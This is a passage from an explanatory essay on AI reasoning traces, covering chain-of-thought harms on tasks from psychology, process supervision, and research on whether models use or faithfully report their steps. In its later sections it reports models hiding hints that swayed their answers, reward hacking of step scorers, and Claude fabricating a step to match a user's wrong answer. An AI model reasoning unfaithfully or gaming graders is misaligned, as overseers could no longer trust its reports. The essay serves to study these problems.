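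The model in the third column started as the base model, which scored 15.6 on the AIME at the beginning of R1-Zero's training, and reached 59.0 by imitating a few thousand edited traces. Because it did not start as R1-Zero, its lower score than R1-Zero's 77.9 does not show that making the traces more human reduced performance. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small size of the starter set.

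The final model still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese mathematics competition and the science questions. Editing for readability may have lowered those scores, as may a later reward for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly reduced performance. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's more favourable account, that starter data designed with human priors led to better performance than R1-Zero's. The final model did score higher in programming and barely higher on the AIME, but it had also gone through another round of imitation training and more reinforcement learning, so the starter data can't explain the whole improvement.

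### Why models' own traces might work better

Steps written by models might teach better than steps recorded by people because people's records omit or distort their thinking, because human wording is a poor fit for the model being trained, or because models can produce many more examples. Most comparisons don't separate these explanations.

There is good evidence that the wording of answers affects how much models learn from them. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) tested Mistral-7B and Llama 2-13B and measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Both models had lower perplexity on answers written by language models than on human answers to the same questions, even when the answers came from another company's model. The models also learned more from answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 than from human ones. Since the questions were the same, the difference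 can't be due to a larger number of examples.

But text can be unpredictable because it is incomplete. If a solution skips two lines of algebra, the next line will surprise almost any reader. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) helps to separate the effects of wording and content, because some of its training sets contained human solutions rewritten in different words. The table gives the accuracy of a Mistral model after each kind of training.

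| Task | Human solutions | Human solutions, reworded | GPT-4's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 44.1% | 50.6% | 61.7% |
| Algebra | 21.1% | 22.2% | 31.5% |
| Geometry | 10.1% | 13.5% | 16.9% |
| Common-sense questions | 67.9% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Short programs | 35.0% | 32.7% | 34.3% |

Rewording human solutions closed 37% of the gap between training on them and training on GPT-4's solutions in school mathematics, 11% in algebra, half in geometry and most of it for common-sense questions. In programming there was no gap. Wording therefore seems to explain part of GPT-4's advantage. Much of the rest in mathematics probably comes from what its solutions contain, such as extra steps. Rewording can also fill in missing steps, in which case these percentages overstate the importance of wording. On the common-sense questions, training on human explanations worked no better than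 training on the bare answers, which gave 68.1%.

People clearly can't produce as many examples as models can. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. For a later round of imitation training, DeepSeek assembled about 805,000 examples, most of them written by an intermediate version of R1. They averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens, or very roughly 3 billion words. At the pace and price MIRI expected for its stories, one author would need more than 1,600 years to write that much, and it would cost about $200 million.

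Yet a model can learn a way of reasoning from a few thousand examples. Li and colleagues gained 12 points with 4,618 traces, and DeepSeek's starter set of a few thousand raised the base model's AIME score by more than 40 points. Larger numbers matter more for reinforcement learning, where the model has to happen to try a good approach before a reward can reinforce it. Because the model writes these attempts itself, it benefits from familiar wording as well as quantity.

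It is much harder to tell how much distortion in human records contributes. The human texts in the comparisons with published scores were worked solutions or explanations, not records of people thinking aloud, and the researchers did not vary what people had to record. These comparisons therefore can't show whether the solutions just left out the writers' search or the writers reasoned differently because they had to write their steps down. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of one model on records of the same problems made under different instructions. Some people would solve the problems silently and write up a solution afterwards, while others would think aloud, justify each step or answer separate parts.

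### How model traces differ from people thinking aloud

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compares human and model traces directly. The researchers used recordings of ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The recordings contained 630 utterances, each followed by an attempt at a step. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next utterance. One version of the prompt included only what the student had just said, and the other added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

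GPT-4.1 wrote much longer and more orderly passages than the students spoke. After a student said only "Two atoms", it offered to go step by step and reconstructed the whole problem. After "Let's get the second hint", it explained the complete solution. Borchers and colleagues also measured how similar each continuation was in meaning to what came before, on a scale where 1 means identical. The model's continuations scored 0.22 higher than the students', and 0.44 higher when it had more context. Length probably accounts for some of the difference, since a long passage that restates the problem will resemble it more than a two-word remark.

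The model also overestimated the students, who got about 36% of the steps right. Its average estimate of their chance of success was 69% with little context and 83% with more. When asked for a yes or no instead, it predicted success on 42% of the steps with little context and 56% with more, so asking for a probability caused much of the overconfidence. In both formats, its predictions hardly differed between the steps students got right and those they got wrong.

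Borchers and colleagues suggest that models write this way because they have learned from expert solutions, which leave out frustration, confusion and the limits of working memory. A perfect imitator trained on such polished records would write this way too, but the researchers did not test their explanation by training a model on other kinds of data. They recommend training on authentic think-alouds as a likely remedy. Their prompt was deliberately simple and did not describe how novices talk, so a more detailed one might have brought the model closer to the students.

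*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* examines how models solve problems as themselves, rather than in the unusual task of pretending to be a struggling student. Researchers labelled parts of about 192,000 traces from 18 models, and of 54 traces from people thinking aloud, according to 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards from the goal, checking a step and generalising from specific cases. People used more abstract ideas, while the models more often listed surface details and moved forward one step at a time. On open-ended problems, such as dilemmas, the models narrowed their approach even further, although their more successful traces used a wider range of elements.

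When the researchers gave models an outline of the kind of reasoning that tended to succeed, performance on complex problems improved by up to 66.7%. The models could therefore reason in these other ways but did not do so unprompted, which suggests that they differ from people partly out of habit. Training on textbook-like steps or rewarding models on problems with checkable answers could have produced this habit. However, the comparison uses only 54 human traces, which can't represent how people in general approach so many kinds of problem.

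### What developers still want from people

Developers still collect data from people, but they now often ask for something other than the steps to an answer. At DeepSeek, annotators rewrote the model's traces and checked its outputs. For tasks that no program can grade reliably, such as writing, DeepSeek still used human annotation to create training examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. With more reinforcement learning, the model began to exploit flaws in the reward.

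The private notes in ThoughtTrace, for example, are about what people wanted from a chatbot, not how they solved a problem. Jin and colleagues had each participant spend up to ten minutes on each of two tasks they chose themselves, with one of 20 models. In their main illustration, someone asks what to prepare for a trip to Brazil and explains in her note that she is an inexperienced traveller and worried about forgetting something. She later notes privately that the chatbot's list is generic and ignores that she is going to a conference, but her next message just asks for a checklist.

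Leading models had difficulty inferring such notes from the conversation. Giving models the notes improved their predictions of what users would do next by a relative 41.7%. The researchers also used the notes to rewrite replies and trained assistants on the rewritten replies, which raised the assistants' win rate in comparisons by 25.6%.

The notes are still selective, because at least 40% of the 17,058 messages have none and participants chose which thoughts to write down. Participants may also be wrong about why they sent a message, in the ways that Nisbett and Wilson described. But an assistant can learn a lot from a reaction even if the user misunderstands its cause. The traveller might be wrong about why the list annoyed her, but the developers would still know that it annoyed her.

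## Does written reasoning hurt models on the tasks where it hurts people?

If models inherit distortions from human records, putting their reasoning into words might hurt them on the same tasks where it hurts people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this directly, in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They took six tasks on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking makes people do worse, and had models either answer immediately or write a chain of thought first.

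The researchers predicted harm on only three tasks, where they thought written reasoning would hurt models for the same reason it hurts people. Other human failures may have causes that models don't share. For example, people who deliberate may choose a worse flat because they have forgotten half of what they read, but a model has the whole description in its prompt.

### Six tasks from psychology

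In the artificial grammar task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to say whether a new string follows them too. People can often do this without knowing how, and some studies find that they do worse when they try to state the rules.

In the face task, the model sees a face and picks the same person out of five candidates. All the faces in each problem have the same race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so an ordinary description would fit every candidate.

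In the task with exceptions, the model learns which of two labels goes with each of ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback, for up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicts the label for eight of the ten, but each vehicle also has its own colour, so remembering the label for each colour gives a perfect score. People who explain the labels tend to look for a general rule and learn more slowly.

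Liu and colleagues expected no harm on the other three tasks. In one, the model judges whether two statements contradict each other, which people do less well after explaining how both could be true. In another, it works out how much water to put in a glass so that the water spills at the same tilt as in a second glass, which people do better when they imagine the movement. In the third, it picks the best of four flats, each described by 80 features.

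| Without → with a chain of thought | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, % correct | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 68.0 → 62.0 |
| Faces, % correct | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 66.0 → 54.6 |
| Exceptions, passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 | not tested |
| Contradictions (largest set), % correct | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 73.2 → 68.2 |
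| Tilting glasses, % correct | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 | 35 → 36 |
| Flats (easiest set), % correct | 80 → 87 | 81 → 95 | 72 → 84 | not tested |

The most telling failure was on the vehicle task, where GPT-4o with a chain of thought got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, even though its prompt still contained the correct labels from earlier passes. Following the 80% rule alone would give the same score.

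The paper's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is weaker evidence than the drop of 23.1 points within GPT-4o. The larger figure compares two different models, GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and OpenAI's o1-preview (57.7%), on 440 of the 4,400 grammar problems. GPT-4o also did better on this subset than on the full set.

The other three tasks don't divide as neatly as predicted. On the contradictions, most models started near chance, so their accuracy couldn't fall much, but Gemini 1.5 Pro started highest and got worse. Liu and colleagues reported no negative effects on these tasks in the 2024 version of the paper, but called the effects mixed in the version published in 2025. Still, psychology seems useful for predicting where a chain of thought fails. On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues compare their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and step-by-step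 answers, and find that theirs include significantly more failures, and larger ones.

### Finding hidden patterns

The closest follow-ups to the grammar task also ask models to work out a pattern from examples. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave nine sets of such problems to 16 models, which scored an average of 5.1 percentage points higher when they answered directly than when they used a chain of thought. Models often reached the right answer despite stating the wrong pattern. In one dataset, models using a chain of thought answered 16.7% of problems correctly, but found the pattern and applied it correctly on 5.3%.

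The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 closed the gap on three of the datasets, averaging 26.8% compared with 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly, but it used about 13 times as much compute. Two smaller reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored much lower.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports larger differences when models had to infer the rules of altered games from a record of play. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. But DeepSeek's reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, far smaller than V3, so size could explain much of that gap.

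### Switching thinking on and off

Many recent models let the user turn thinking on or off, which allows a better comparison because the weights stay the same. The results vary by model and task.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could handle individual characters, for example by recognising palindromes. When the prompt had no worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking (95.5%) than without (91.9%). With four examples, it did worse with thinking (88.6%) than without (95.2%), mostly because it failed to recognise real palindromes. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks that it could nearly always do anyway. Larni and colleagues caution that turning thinking on or off also changes the prompt format and output length.

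*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests models on common-sense puzzles, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. Tang also reports that thinking lowered scores in some categories, including a 26.7-point drop for GPT-5.4 on intuitive physics, but each category has only five questions. The paper reports ten runs per question but 300 answers in total, which implies three runs, and the category scores also fit three. With three runs, the drop would be four answers out of 15.

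Thinking has a much clearer effect on implied meanings. When someone says that some students passed, listeners usually conclude that not all of them did. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models what such a speaker meant. With thinking, 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally, so they more often took "some" to allow for "all". GPT-5 chose the "not all" reading 20.6 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved 8.9 points in the opposite direction, and the direction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format.

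Kou and colleagues also cut traces short and asked for an answer at each cutoff. Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading 36% of the time with no trace, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% at the end. Neither reading is a mistake, and people seem to shift the other way, toward "not all", when they have longer to think. In some experiments, which other researchers dispute, adults under time pressure were more willing to accept "Some elephants are mammals", which is acceptable only if "some" can mean "all". So the models don't seem to be copying the way extra thinking changes people's answers.

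*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested a prediction drawn from the grammar task: if a chain of thought disrupts learned associations, it should also weaken stereotypes, such as pairing men's names with career words. On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is fully stereotyped, thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18. It barely changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and it did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups. These results count against the idea that thinking disrupts learned associations in general. Claude's training to avoid stereotypes is a more likely explanation for its lower score.

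These newer studies did not repeat Liu and colleagues' tasks with faces or vehicles, so they can't show whether current models still fail on them. The 2024 results suggest that a model's ability may matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the best at recognising faces, lost only 3 points on that task, while three weaker models lost 11 to 14.

### Leaving a right answer

A model can also reach a right answer, keep reasoning, and end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking. They tested mostly models that reason about images, cutting off each reasoning trace after every step and making the model answer immediately. One of these models, R1-VL, solved 52.8% of a set of visual mathematics problems, but would have solved 68.5% if it had stopped at its first right answer each time.

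Only someone who already knows the answer could stop it there, and the method also gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, and the researchers check its answer five times, the last time at the end. The chance that it is right at some point but wrong at the end is

0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 51%,

although it never knew anything. Caldarella and colleagues have a reasonable reply. Luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, but models lost a right answer on 11% of those and 24% of questions with free-form answers, where guessing rarely works. The free-form questions may also have been harder, however.

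Simply shortening the traces does not solve the problem. Early stopping removed up to half of the unnecessary reasoning, but models lost right answers no less often. On questions about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that capping thinking worked better. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that are given a correct answer, discard it and resume thinking.

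This differs from verbal overshadowing, because a model that loses a right answer may have needed written reasoning to find it.

### Why people and models might fail alike

When a chain of thought hurts a model's performance on a task that people also do worse when they talk through it, the model may have copied a human habit, such as looking for a simple rule whenever it has to explain something. Or language may be a poor medium for the task, for both people and models. The length of the text could also be the cause, by separating the answer from the material it depends on or by adding chances for error. These explanations predict different results if researchers change the experiment.

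| Change to the experiment | Copied human habit | Limits of language | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of equal length | Harm mostly disappears | Harm mostly disappears | Harm remains |
| Train copies of the model on equally long traces with different habits | Harm varies with the habit | Harm remains | Harm remains |
| Choose a task whose relevant details are easy to name | Harm can remain | Harm disappears | Harm remains |

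Zheng and colleagues made the first of these changes. They had six models recite up to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down from as high as 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers moved a model's reasoning in front of the examples, so that the reasoning no longer separated the examples from the answer. That separation might also be why thinking hurt Qwen3.6-27B on palindromes only when the prompt had examples. But length was not the whole cause, because on two datasets models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer.

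Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how longer reasoning could do harm. If *e* is the error in the model's current belief, each step changes it to

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γεₖ,

where γ is how far the model moves in response to the step, α is how well the step addresses the problem, and ε is random noise. They conclude that error falls up to some best length and then rises. But if γ and α are constant and α is positive, the average squared error moves steadily towards a fixed level and never turns back up. The rise depends on an extra term for steps that vary in how well they address the problem. What looks like harm from length may therefore be harm from bad steps, which longer traces have more chances to include. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) locates the errors instead in the model's limited capacity for attention. It also cites evidence that the best length shrinks as models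 become more capable.

The limits of language are a plausible cause in the face task, since Liu and colleagues matched the faces on the features people usually describe. They can't be the cause in the vehicle task, because colours are easy to name. The limits may also differ between people and models. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the labels and tried to write the instruction behind them. For some concepts, such as comic voice, their projections suggest that even much stronger models would not fully succeed. But people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of the concepts that models struggled to convey. Agreeing on a concept is easier than explaining it, so this doesn't show that people could have put those concepts into words.

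Copying from text can leave a distinctive pattern of errors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. This is probably because people write 30 more often than 29, since neither length nor the limits of language would make 29 so much harder. Liu and colleagues did not look for this kind of pattern in their tasks.

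Kou and colleagues come closer to identifying where a habit comes from by comparing published versions of a model from different stages of training. Before any training on thinking traces, OLMo-3 took "some" to mean "not all" in 76% of cases when it answered without thinking. After imitation training on such traces, it did so in 40%, whereas after reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same starting point, the figure was 78%. This suggests that OLMo-3 learned the habit from the traces, but in a Qwen model, imitating R1's traces raised the figure from 41% to 86%. Imitation may therefore shift how a model interprets "some" in either direction, and these comparisons don't isolate what in the traces was responsible.

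A shared failure alone is even weaker evidence that a model inherited a human distortion. Liu and colleagues varied the prompt, not the training data, so they could not show that the human records contained the distortion or that the model learned it from them. The same outcome can also have different causes. People in the robber experiments had to remember a face, and the harm depended heavily on when they described it, whereas the face stayed in the models' input throughout.

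The vehicle task would be a good test of whether models inherit the habit from human records, because words can express what the task requires and researchers can control the length of the records. They could train one copy of a model on records of people explaining each label, and another on equally long records of people recalling earlier vehicles by colour. If the habit comes from the records, the first copy should get stuck at eight out of ten correct far more often than the second.

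## Does supervising readable steps make them the steps the model uses?

Imitation training uses reasoning traces as given, while process supervision adds a grader who checks each step. Supporters of process supervision hope it will teach models to reason in steps that people can follow. But the grader sees only the text, so a model could get a perfect score for steps that played no part in its answer.

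### Marking the first mistake

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They had a model solve school mathematics problems and asked annotators, who could see a reference solution, to mark the model's first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that was wrong or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled all steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

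With these labels, the researchers trained a second language model, the step scorer, to estimate after each step the probability that the solution is correct so far. They first used it to choose among 96 finished solutions to a problem. Then, in training, the solving model generated 96 candidates for each step and the scorer picked one, until the solution was complete. The solving model then learned to imitate these solutions. For comparison, the researchers trained an outcome scorer only to predict whether the final answer would be right.

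| Training of the solving model | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
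| On human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On human solutions, then on steps the scorer picked | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on human solutions also counts as process supervision here, because it tells the model what to write at every step. It barely changed how often the final answer was wrong, but it made faulty steps much rarer. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote the false step "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and reached the correct answer of 12.

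The figures for faulty steps are rough, because annotators checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if only one had to.

Unexpectedly, the outcome scorer agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the pattern may not hold in other fields, where bad steps lead to results that people like more often than they do in mathematics.

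### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scaled the method up at OpenAI with GPT-4 and harder problems. Labellers called a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, since that might have biased them towards one route. They mostly saw solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current scorer, since these exposed the scorer's mistakes. For most of the project, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

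The scorer gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies them:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A single doubtful step is enough to give a whole solution a low score. A ten-step solution in which every step gets 0.98 scores about 0.82, but if one of those steps gets 0.2 instead, the score falls to about 0.17.

Lightman and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Choosing the solution with the highest step score gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome scorer and 69.6% for the most common answer. Because the two scorers had been trained on different solutions, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large step scorer in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results.

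Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning because it encourages models to follow a process that people endorse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) went further, saying the method "directly trains the model" to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. But in the experiment, the labels trained only the scorer. The researchers deliberately left out the next stage, which would use the scorer's feedback to train the model that writes the solutions. The scorer picked better solutions from 1,860 attempts, but it didn't change how the model wrote them.

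The argument is therefore a prediction about text, at a stage that the experiment omitted. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in its activations, the numbers passed between its network's layers. They made an exception for strictly modular systems, which resemble the systems Ought had in mind.

### Step checking since 2025

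DeepSeek abandoned step scorers when it developed R1. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that in long training runs, models tend to exploit the flaws of any learned scorer (reward hacking), whether it judges steps or outcomes. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, DeepSeek also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) suggests on theoretical grounds that process supervision's statistical advantage may be less fundamental than researchers had thought.

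Other developers kept step scorers but looked for cheaper labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. A false step can therefore score well if the model usually recovers from it.

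Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a checker that reasons about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. They reward only the prediction. If checking the steps helps with the prediction, the checker should learn to check them well, much as Uesato and colleagues' outcome scorer seems to have done. A checker with 4 billion parameters performed strongly after training on only 3,200 solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports the best results among scorers trained on outcomes, but also reports that these scorers still lag behind those trained on human step labels.

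Grading steps with a language model has its own problems. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared fixed rules for checking steps with grades from GPT-4o-mini. The model trained on those grades often wrote informal traces that sounded like someone thinking aloud. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini rewarded self-questioning as a sign of careful reasoning, whether or not the claims were true. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit a grader in this way, and combines step scores with checks of the final answer.

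These methods differ in who or what judges a step, but they are all designed to reward steps that are correct or lead to correct answers, and none of them checks whether the model used the step.

### Valid steps and used steps

A step is valid if it is true and follows from what came before. A model uses a step if changing the step would change its answer, or at least the probability of that answer. A reader can check validity from the text, but generally needs an experiment to find out whether the model used the step.

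| | The model uses the step | The model doesn't use the step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | It writes 17 × 45 = 765 and takes its answer from that line | It already has 765 and writes out correct working anyway |
| Invalid | It writes 17 × 45 = 755 and gives that as its answer | It writes 17 × 45 = 755 but still answers 765 |

Process supervision penalises the steps in the bottom row. It can't distinguish the left column from the right, because the reward depends only on the question and the text, so two models that write the same text for the same question get the same reward even if they computed it differently.

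Training a model on human records can also change whether a step affects the outcome. Suppose that half of MIRI's authors put a centaur in the forest and half put a dragon there, for reasons they don't notice. Afterwards, 90% of the centaur authors write that the forest needed a guardian and 10% that it needed a menace. The dragon authors give the same two reasons in the opposite proportions. All these reasons are confabulated, and giving an author a different one would not change the creature she had already chosen.

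If the record puts the reason before the creature, a model trained on it will write the reason first. Once a perfect imitator has written "guardian", it will choose a centaur with probability

P(centaur | guardian) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If someone changes "guardian" to "menace" before the model continues, the probability falls to 0.1. The model's choice therefore depends heavily on a reason that the author added only after choosing. Because the record puts that reason before the choice, the model learned to use the rationalisation as a real step.

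A model trained on an accurate record of someone's reasoning can still reach the answer without using the recorded steps. Suppose a student adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one, and writes down exactly what she did. The question alone determines the answer, so a model can predict "95" perfectly by reading her working or by ignoring it and doing the sum some other way. Imitation training rewards both equally. If the model already has a quick way of adding, it may learn to reproduce her steps without using them to get the answer.

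Whether a model uses its steps depends partly on how hard the problem is. Puduppully and colleagues' small models could solve short word problems without useful text, but did far better on long ones after training on correct traces, so they must have been using what they wrote on the long problems. Process supervision makes most sense for problems like these, because the model can't solve them without its written steps, and better steps should produce better answers. But the model uses the steps because it needs them, not because a marker approved them.

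### Planted hints

Researchers can look for influences missing from a trace by planting a hint. They ask a model the same question with and without the hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C when the note is included, the note probably influenced it, and they check whether the trace mentions the note. Nisbett and Wilson tested people in much the same way.

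The best-known test of reasoning models is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of its traces on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made such acknowledgements more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

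Newer tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found higher rates of acknowledgement in the thinking text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a test of 12 such models with six types of hint, in which a keyword search found acknowledgements in 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of final answers. The gap is much wider for some models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers.

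These results don't show that models have become more open since 2025, because the models and methods differ. Even on the same material, one automatic judge in *Lie to Me* rated 69.7% of cases as faithful and another method rated 82.6%. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please the user, the two differed by 43 points. A keyword search can't easily distinguish "the professor says C, but I should check" from "the professor says C, so I'll go with that".

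A planted hint tests whether the model leaves an influence out of its written reasoning, but not whether it uses the steps it does write. The hint might lead the model to a particular line of reasoning without being mentioned in it, and the answer could still depend on every step. Similarly, Professor Moody's mood affected the mark he gave only by making the essay look pedestrian. Conversely, a trace might mention the hint and then include a page of calculations that the model never used.

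### Editing and cutting traces

Researchers can test whether a model uses a step by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into ordinary chains of thought, few of the answers changed. This suggests the model wasn't relying much on the text, but it may also have detected some of the mistakes and corrected for them. Checking whether the model corrects the mistake in what it writes next can partly separate these explanations.

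Researchers can also cut a trace short, as Caldarella and colleagues did. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the removed steps to reach it, though they could still have been a useful check.

Some reasoning steps affect the answer much more than others. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites a 2025 study by Bogdan and colleagues, which found that sentences about planning or handling uncertainty influence the answer most. Another study in the survey, by Kang and colleagues, found that when models reflect on an answer they have already reached, they usually confirm it. Yet training on traces with such reflection made models more likely to get their first answer right. Text that has little effect on the answer when a model writes it can therefore still be useful for training, as the swapped maze traces were.

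A third approach is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study, *Reasoning Theater*, which used probes and found that models settled on an answer early but continued to write out reasoning. This is good evidence that some of the later text does not affect the answer, but it is not conclusive, because a different later step might still have changed the answer.

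### How Claude added 36 and 59

Tracing a computation from input to output can show more of how a model reaches an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published such traces for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore built a substitute for parts of the network from units called features, which more often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features activated which on the way to an answer, then tested the important links by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

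In one example, Claude had to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It used two routes in parallel. In one, features for the approximate size of each number combined to indicate a total of around 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that combination, much like an entry in a memorised addition table, which indicated that the total ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

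People learn a different method at school. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. They have to add the units before they can complete the tens. Claude's two routes ran in parallel, and the rough one didn't use an exact carry.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Every step is valid, and a marker would have approved them all, but Claude didn't do the sum that way. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its head without any such guide. Nobody has written a textbook that teaches addition by Claude's method, so Claude had no description of that method to imitate.

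The people who wrote those explanations may well have described their own methods accurately. The model's explanation didn't match its own method because it learned the description separately from the skill. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly explained a choice with a plausible theory from their culture, though Claude's theory is true of most people who do sums on paper.

Because Claude gave its explanation after the answer, this example does not show that models ignore steps they write beforehand. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have read those words when it produced the answer. Anthropic also traced examples in which Claude wrote its reasoning first, and found that it used the steps in some but not others. In an easy problem that involved the square root of 0.64, features for the intermediate result became active as Claude wrote the step, so it seems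 to have done the calculation. In a harder problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote as if it had calculated the cosine, but the researchers found no sign that it had.

In the third and most troubling example, Claude had to multiply a cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out by hand that the result was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Tracing showed that Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a step that led to it. An editing test might well have suggested that Claude was using the step, since changing 0.8 could have changed the answer, but it would not have revealed where the step came from.

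These are single examples from a model released in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so Claude may have used other routes that the researchers didn't see. Still, the two parallel routes explain how it got the right answer, and nothing the researchers found resembled the carrying described in Claude's explanation.

### Self-reports that are partly right

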